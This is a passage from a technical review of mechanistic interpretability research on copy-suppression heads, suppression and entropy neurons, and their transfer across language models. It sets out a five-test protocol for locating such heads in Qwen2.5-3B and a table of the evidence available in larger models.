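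*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar difference for heads that help a model recognize what kind of task a prompt contains. Removing the top 3% of these heads, chosen on one sentiment dataset, reduced accuracy on a second sentiment dataset to almost zero in three Llama models. In Yi-34B, the same procedure mainly reduced accuracy on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

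Even within one model, a circuit found for one variant of a task may not work for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other, in 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. These results are compatible with those on retrieval heads because the experiments test different things. Removing a group of heads shows whether other tasks need them. Keeping only one variant's circuit removes everything else, including any components that only the other variant needs.

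If suppression components behave like retrieval heads, a list of prompts on which one model copies too readily should be more useful in a second model than a list of the heads that restrain the copying. The experiments with false claims fit this prediction. GPT-2 Small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all tended to repeat the claim, but strengthening the selected heads had very different effects across the models. However, the experiments covered only these three models, and the method for selecting heads varied slightly.

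### The cost of a wrong assumption

Suppose a researcher assumes a new model has no suppression heads. A copying head adds 2.0 to the logit of "love", and an unnoticed suppression head subtracts 1.0. When the researcher ablates the copying head, the suppression head has less to respond to and subtracts only 0.4. The logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0, so the ablation understates the copying head's direct contribution by 30%.

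An overlooked suppressor can also make an incomplete circuit look better than it is. A circuit's score is usually its performance as a fraction of the full model's, as in Shao and colleagues' study. Leaving L10H7 out of an IOI circuit would raise the circuit's performance, because the head lowers the correct name's logit. The circuit could then score above 100% because it omits part of what the model does. To reduce the risk of missing such heads, Tigges and colleagues measure differences in logits instead of probabilities where the task allows it, since logit differences may be better at detecting negative components.

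With entropy neurons, the error comes from using direct logit attribution. This method would assign an effect of exactly zero to the neuron in the earlier two-dimensional example, although the neuron lowers the leading token's probability from 87% to 67%. Comparing ablations with and without a frozen normalization scale, as Stolfo and colleagues did, reveals the effect.

Assuming too much similarity causes a different problem. A researcher who expects a counterpart of L10H7 at the same relative depth might search only the last four layers of a 32-layer model. That search would miss L26H28 in Llama 2 7B and all three heads that lower copied answers in Pythia 6.9B. The researcher could then conclude that the model has no such heads, and so make the first error too.

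Scoring every head in a model takes much less work than fully explaining one, and a missed suppressor can distort many later experiments. So it is reasonable to assume that a new model has suppression components until a search suggests otherwise, but not to assume anything about their depth, strength or response to interventions.

### Taking the claim about L10H7 to a new model

Qwen2.5-3B is a good test case. It has 576 attention heads in 36 layers, and nobody seems to have searched them for copy suppression. The claim to test is that at least one head attends to an earlier token because the model is about to repeat it, and lowers that token's logit. The tests go from the easiest to the most demanding, and only the first needs to cover every head.

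| Test | Supports the claim | Weakens it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On ordinary text, where the leading prediction has already appeared, measure each head's direct effect on that token | A few heads lower it far more than the rest | Many heads each lower it slightly | No head lowers it consistently |
| 2. OV weights: calculate what a head writes when it attends to each token | The attended token is among the 30 most lowered, for most of the vocabulary | This holds only for one class of tokens, such as names | The head raises the attended token, or mainly lowers unrelated ones |
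| 3. QK weights: use each token's unembedding vector as the query | The predicted token draws the most attention, but not in the control described below | There is no clear pattern | The head attends to copies of the current word, whatever the model predicts |
| 4. Replace what earlier copying heads pass to the head | Attention to the copied token falls sharply | Attention falls slightly | Attention stays the same |
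| 5. Remove everything from the head except copy suppression | Most of its effect remains, and more than for other heads | Other heads score just as high | Little of its effect remains, even after allowing for related tokens |

The original tests need some adjustments for Qwen. Its vocabulary is about three times the size of GPT-2's, so the cutoff in the second test rises from the ten most lowered tokens to about 30. This model also has tied embeddings, so the third test needs the same control as in GPT-2 Small, with ordinary embeddings as queries. Qwen encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, so the third test should cover several distances. A single calculation was enough for GPT-2 Small.

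The fourth test should count the most because it is the only one that changes the prediction and checks whether the head responds. A head can pass the first two by suppressing every token it attends to, regardless of what the model predicts. It can also fail the third while doing copy suppression, because the predicted token may be encoded in another direction. To run the fourth test, the researcher has to find the heads that copy the word forward, then replace their outputs with those from a similar text in which a different word repeats.

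If one head fails the test, that refutes the claim only for that head. To reject the claim for the whole model, a researcher would have to find in the first test that none of the 576 heads consistently lowers the repeated token's score. Even then, MLP neurons might lower it, and the function would recur in a different kind of component.

L32H4 is an obvious candidate because it suppresses the correct answer when the model counts letters, although that isn't copy suppression. It is also in the layer that L10H7's relative depth predicts ($35 \times 10/11 \approx 32$). If it passed all five tests on ordinary text, it would be a copy suppression head with at least one other function.

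Passing the tests would establish only the first two of the five claims. The researcher would then know the head's layer, but would still need to measure its importance with a separate ablation on ordinary text and test any intervention separately. With only one training run available, they also couldn't tell whether another Qwen model of the same size would develop the same head.

### The largest and newest models tested

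| Component | Most demanding test and largest model | Weaker tests in larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression head | All the tests above: GPT-2 Small (2019). The last one, with results summed over heads: Pythia 2.8B (2023) | Scores on ordinary text: Llama 2 13B (2023). OV weights only: Llama 3.1 70B (2024) |
| Suppression neuron | Output weights compared with activations: GPT-2 Medium (2019 design) | Output weights only: Pythia 6.9B (2023), OLMo-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B (2024), and the looped model Ouro (2025) |
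| Entropy neuron | Ablation with a frozen normalization scale: LLaMA2 7B (2023). The newest model is Gemma 2B (2024) | Link with induction heads: Llama 3.1 8B (2024) by ablation, Qwen3 8B (2025) by correlation |

The most complete evidence therefore comes from GPT-2 Small, the oldest and smallest of the models. Llama 3.1 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters, but the search in that model covered only what heads would write, not when they attend. Most of the tests also used base models, while the public mostly uses models trained further as assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared entropy neurons in the two kinds of model, but only by their weights.

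*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) ran causal tests on individual heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so size is not the main obstacle to better tests. The heads it studied pick out the items in a list that meet a condition. The 8B and 9B versions have these heads too, but there they work across a slightly narrower range of tasks. Results from a small model can therefore misrepresent how general a head's role is in a larger one, even when both models have that kind of head.

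Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of three newer open models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen3.5-9B, but they were studying negation and did not test for any of the three kinds of suppression component. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, whose weights are not public, they could compare only the answers. When a question that these two models had answered correctly was negated, they changed their answer in 48% and 60% of cases, within the range of 29% to 63% for the six open models. The same mechanism or a different one could produce this similar behavior, and only the companies that hold the weights can test which it is.
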